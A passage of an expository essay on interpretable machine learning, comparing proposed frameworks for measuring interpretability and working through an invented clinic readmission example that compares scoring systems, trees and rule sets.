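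For example, the age term in the hospital's linear model is 0.11 × age. It contributes 8.14 points at 74, which is the average of 7.04 at 64 and 9.24 at 84. The age curve in the additive model fails this test because it contributes 1.5 at 75, but the average of its values at 65 and 85 (0.5 and 1.5) is 1.

This language can express exactly what kind of reasoning a reader can manage, but not how much effort it takes. A tree with four leaves and a tree with 400 are both constant within each leaf's region, so the limit on the number of regions has to come from the reader. The reader also has to fix the boundaries in advance, whereas an ordinary tree algorithm chooses them from the data.

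*The Standard Interpretable Model*'s comparison of methods marks linear models and decision trees as meeting none of the three conditions, because these forms rely on their inputs already being meaningful concepts and do nothing to ensure that they are. On this theory, a tree could be interpretable on a table of ages and diagnoses but not on pixels, so interpretability is not a property of the model class, even for small trees.

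People can test the condition on meaning directly. In an experiment in the same work, three models that process both images and text ranked images by redness, often in the wrong order. For two of the models, the answer could depend on which image came first.

The work also concludes that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability is only a result of how people design models. Its experiments with language models only partly support this. A model that used only labelled concepts had a perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a component that could use information outside those concepts closed most of the gap. In the most accurate version, this component couldn't affect how the concept-based part learned, but the predictions still depended partly on something the reader couldn't follow. Switching the component off raised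 the perplexity to roughly that of the model with only labelled concepts.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses four conditions for interpretability. The user must be able to predict the model's outputs, the model must keep only the information it needs for the task, its concepts must match the user's, and the user must be able to reason about its structure. The condition on information makes it feasible to check the model's predictions. With 40 yes-or-no columns, checking every prediction would take about 1.1 trillion comparisons, but it takes only eight if just three columns matter.

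Their example of the condition on structure keeps the model and the data fixed and changes only the reader. The model predicts a high probability when exactly one of two features is present. A student who can only add up weighted features can't reproduce the model's predictions, for the same reason that a linear model can't express the switch pattern. A researcher who can also subtract something when both features are present can reproduce them. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

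Both proposals make it possible to prove that a model meets a stated requirement. *The Standard Interpretable Model* correctly holds that such a proof needs no user study, because only the choice of requirement depends on people. But the difficult part of choosing a form is finding out what a nurse or loan officer can reason about, and neither proposal measures that.

### Different units for different families

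Guidotti and colleagues developed their 2025 formalization for a project called MIMOSA, which aims to produce models that are accurate, interpretable, fair, private and consistent with known causes. They divide interpretable models into three families, based on feature weights, rules and similar past cases, and give each family its own measures of complexity:

| Family | Complexity of one prediction | Complexity of the whole model |
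|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | coefficients that affect the prediction | number and size of all coefficients |
| Rules and trees | conditions in the rule or path | number of rules, depth and branching |
| Similar cases | cases retrieved | cases stored |

The framework illustrates the model families with artificial data on Covid patients. A nearest-neighbour model retrieves five similar patients, and a tree uses at most three tests. It is helpful to distinguish interpreting one prediction from interpreting the whole model, but the framework gives no way to convert five patients into an equivalent number of tests.

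The same example shows why a framework must also check what features mean. In the sample of patients that Guidotti and colleagues print, those with Covid have lower lung capacities than those without, yet one of the fitted rules predicts Covid when lung capacity is high. The rule is as short as a rule can be and its only feature is familiar, but a lung specialist would question it at once.

Guidotti and colleagues also recommend comparing several equally accurate models (the Rashomon set) and choosing the one that best meets the other requirements. The frameworks based on steps, programs and symmetries do not include this procedure.

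### Accuracy about the data and about the model

*Interpretable machine learning* (2019), by Murdoch and colleagues, offers three criteria instead of a formula. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. *Descriptive accuracy* is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. *Relevancy* is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

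These criteria separate two mistakes that a single error score would not distinguish. A three-line rule list that a hospital uses to make decisions may predict badly, even though a reader can see exactly how it works. If the hospital instead uses a neural network and explains it with a three-line surrogate, the predictions may be excellent but the explanation may be wrong. Relevancy depends on the reader and the purpose, but Murdoch and colleagues give no unit for measuring it.

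By contrast, *Understanding Interpretability by generalized distillation in Supervised Classification* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) leaves human readers out of its definition of interpretability to avoid subjective bias. It defines a model's interpretability by how much of its behaviour another model can learn to imitate. The imitator need not be easier for people to read, so one neural network can "interpret" another. A hospital therefore can't use this measure to find out which form its nurses will understand.

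### Seven requirements

The gaps in these proposals, together with the evidence on the forms themselves, suggest what a full framework would need.

1. *A stated question and reader.* Complexity theory shows that trees make some questions easier and linear models make others easier, so a form has no single cost until someone chooses the question. The student and the researcher show that the cost also depends on who is asking.
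2. *A check on features and correlations.* The reader has to recognise the features, and the modeller has to check whether each feature is related to the outcome by itself or only corrects another one.
3. *An accuracy floor.* Without one, the empty model always wins.
4. *A common language.* The modeller needs to see when a scoring system and a tree make the same predictions, because the choice between them is then only about the reader.
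5. *A cost scale that works across forms.* Counting nodes or steps is a start, but the relative cost of a split, a coefficient and an "or" has to come from measurements of people's time and mistakes.
6. *A rule for near-ties.* If several models are almost equally accurate, the framework should say how to choose and should require the modeller to report the alternatives. Otherwise a lender can pick whichever model sounds best.
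7. *A test with users.* Even a good cost scale predicts only average difficulty, and the people who will use the model may not be average.

The table shows how far each proposal meets these requirements. "Partly" means the proposal raises the issue or covers some cases but doesn't give a full procedure.

| Requirement | Bersimas and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | *The Standard Interpretable Model* | Guidotti and colleagues | Murdoch and colleagues |
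|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reader | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| Features and correlations | partly | no | partly | partly | no |
| Accuracy floor | partly | no | no | partly | partly |
| Common language | partly | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cost scale across forms | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Near-ties | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Test with users | no | no | no | no | no |

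Combining the proposals would cover most of the rows. A modeller could write every candidate as a program, use paths to look for misleading coefficients, and compare near-ties as Guidotti and colleagues recommend. The cost scale and the user test would still be missing, and both require experiments with people.

### Choosing a form for one clinic

An invented example shows how the requirements work together. A clinic wants to predict which patients will return to hospital, and has grouped 100 past patients by three yes-or-no features.

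| Repeated admissions | 70 or over | Diabetes | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 30 | 3 |
| no | no | yes | 12 | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 18 | 3 |
| no | yes | yes | 14 | 10 |
| yes | no | no | 8 | 6 |
| yes | no | yes | 5 | 4 |
| yes | yes | no | 7 | 5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 6 | 6 |

The staff understand all three features, and each is related to readmission by itself. For example, 59% of patients with diabetes were readmitted, compared with 27% of the others. A positive weight on diabetes therefore wouldn't mislead a reader about the direction of the association.

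The clinic sets an accuracy floor of 80%. No model that uses only one or two of the three features is more than 77% accurate, so the model needs all three. Only three of the 256 possible ways to classify the eight groups reach the floor. The best is 83% accurate and flags patients who have repeated admissions, or who are at least 70 and have diabetes.

The other two models are each 80% accurate. One makes an exception for younger diabetics with repeated admissions, and the other for older non-diabetics with repeated admissions. So in some cases, having diabetes or being older would stop the model from flagging a patient. With only 100 patients, a three-point difference could be due to chance, so accuracy alone isn't a strong reason to reject these two. Their trees are no larger than the best model's, but both follow the switch pattern, so no scoring system can express them. Doctors would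 also find the exceptions hard to justify. The clinic reports these two models but chooses the best model.

The hospital's scoring system, four-leaf tree and two-rule set all make the same predictions as that model, so the three forms are equally accurate. The clinic can choose among them according to the question it needs to answer.

If the clinic has to write to each flagged patient and give the reasons, the rule set is best because its explanations are the shortest on average. The clinic can quote the shortest rule that applies, which has one condition for the 26 patients with repeated admissions and two for the other 14, an average of 1.35. The tree's paths average 1.70 conditions because the path for those 14 patients includes the unnecessary condition that they haven't had repeated admissions. A letter that lists all of a patient's points from the scoring system would give 1.95 reasons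 on average.

A manager who plans beds needs to know instead how many patients the model will flag. The tree is best for this. Two of its leaves predict readmission, and no patient can be in both, so the manager adds 26 and 14 to get 40. With the rule set, the manager would add 26 and 20, then subtract the 6 patients who meet both rules. With the scoring system, five different combinations of features reach the threshold.

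Finally, suppose a nurse has time to phone only six patients and wants to reach those most likely to return. Under the scoring system, six patients have the highest score, 4 points, and all six were readmitted. The tree's highest-risk leaf has 26 patients, and six chosen at random from it would include about 4.8 who returned, on average. The rule set doesn't rank the 40 patients it flags, and six chosen at random from them would include about 4.7. The nurse could improve on this by first phoning the patients who meet both rules, but that amounts to using the rule set as a scoring system.

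| Question | Scoring system | Tree | Rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: average number of reasons quoted (fewer is better) | 1.95 | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| Bed planning: numbers to look up (fewer is better) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Six phone calls: patients reached who returned (more is better) | 6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Because the three forms make the same predictions, the clinic can keep one model and print it in three ways. This is practical only when the model is short in every form. If the model were "at least 6 of 11 symptoms", the scoring system would have 11 weights, but the letters would have to list 462 rules.

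The differences in the table are also small enough that a user test could overturn them. Patients might prefer a letter that mentions their age and diabetes as well as their repeated admissions, just as some people preferred longer rules about mushrooms. Before settling on the forms, the clinic should show a few patients both kinds of letter, and time the manager and some nurses on their own tasks.
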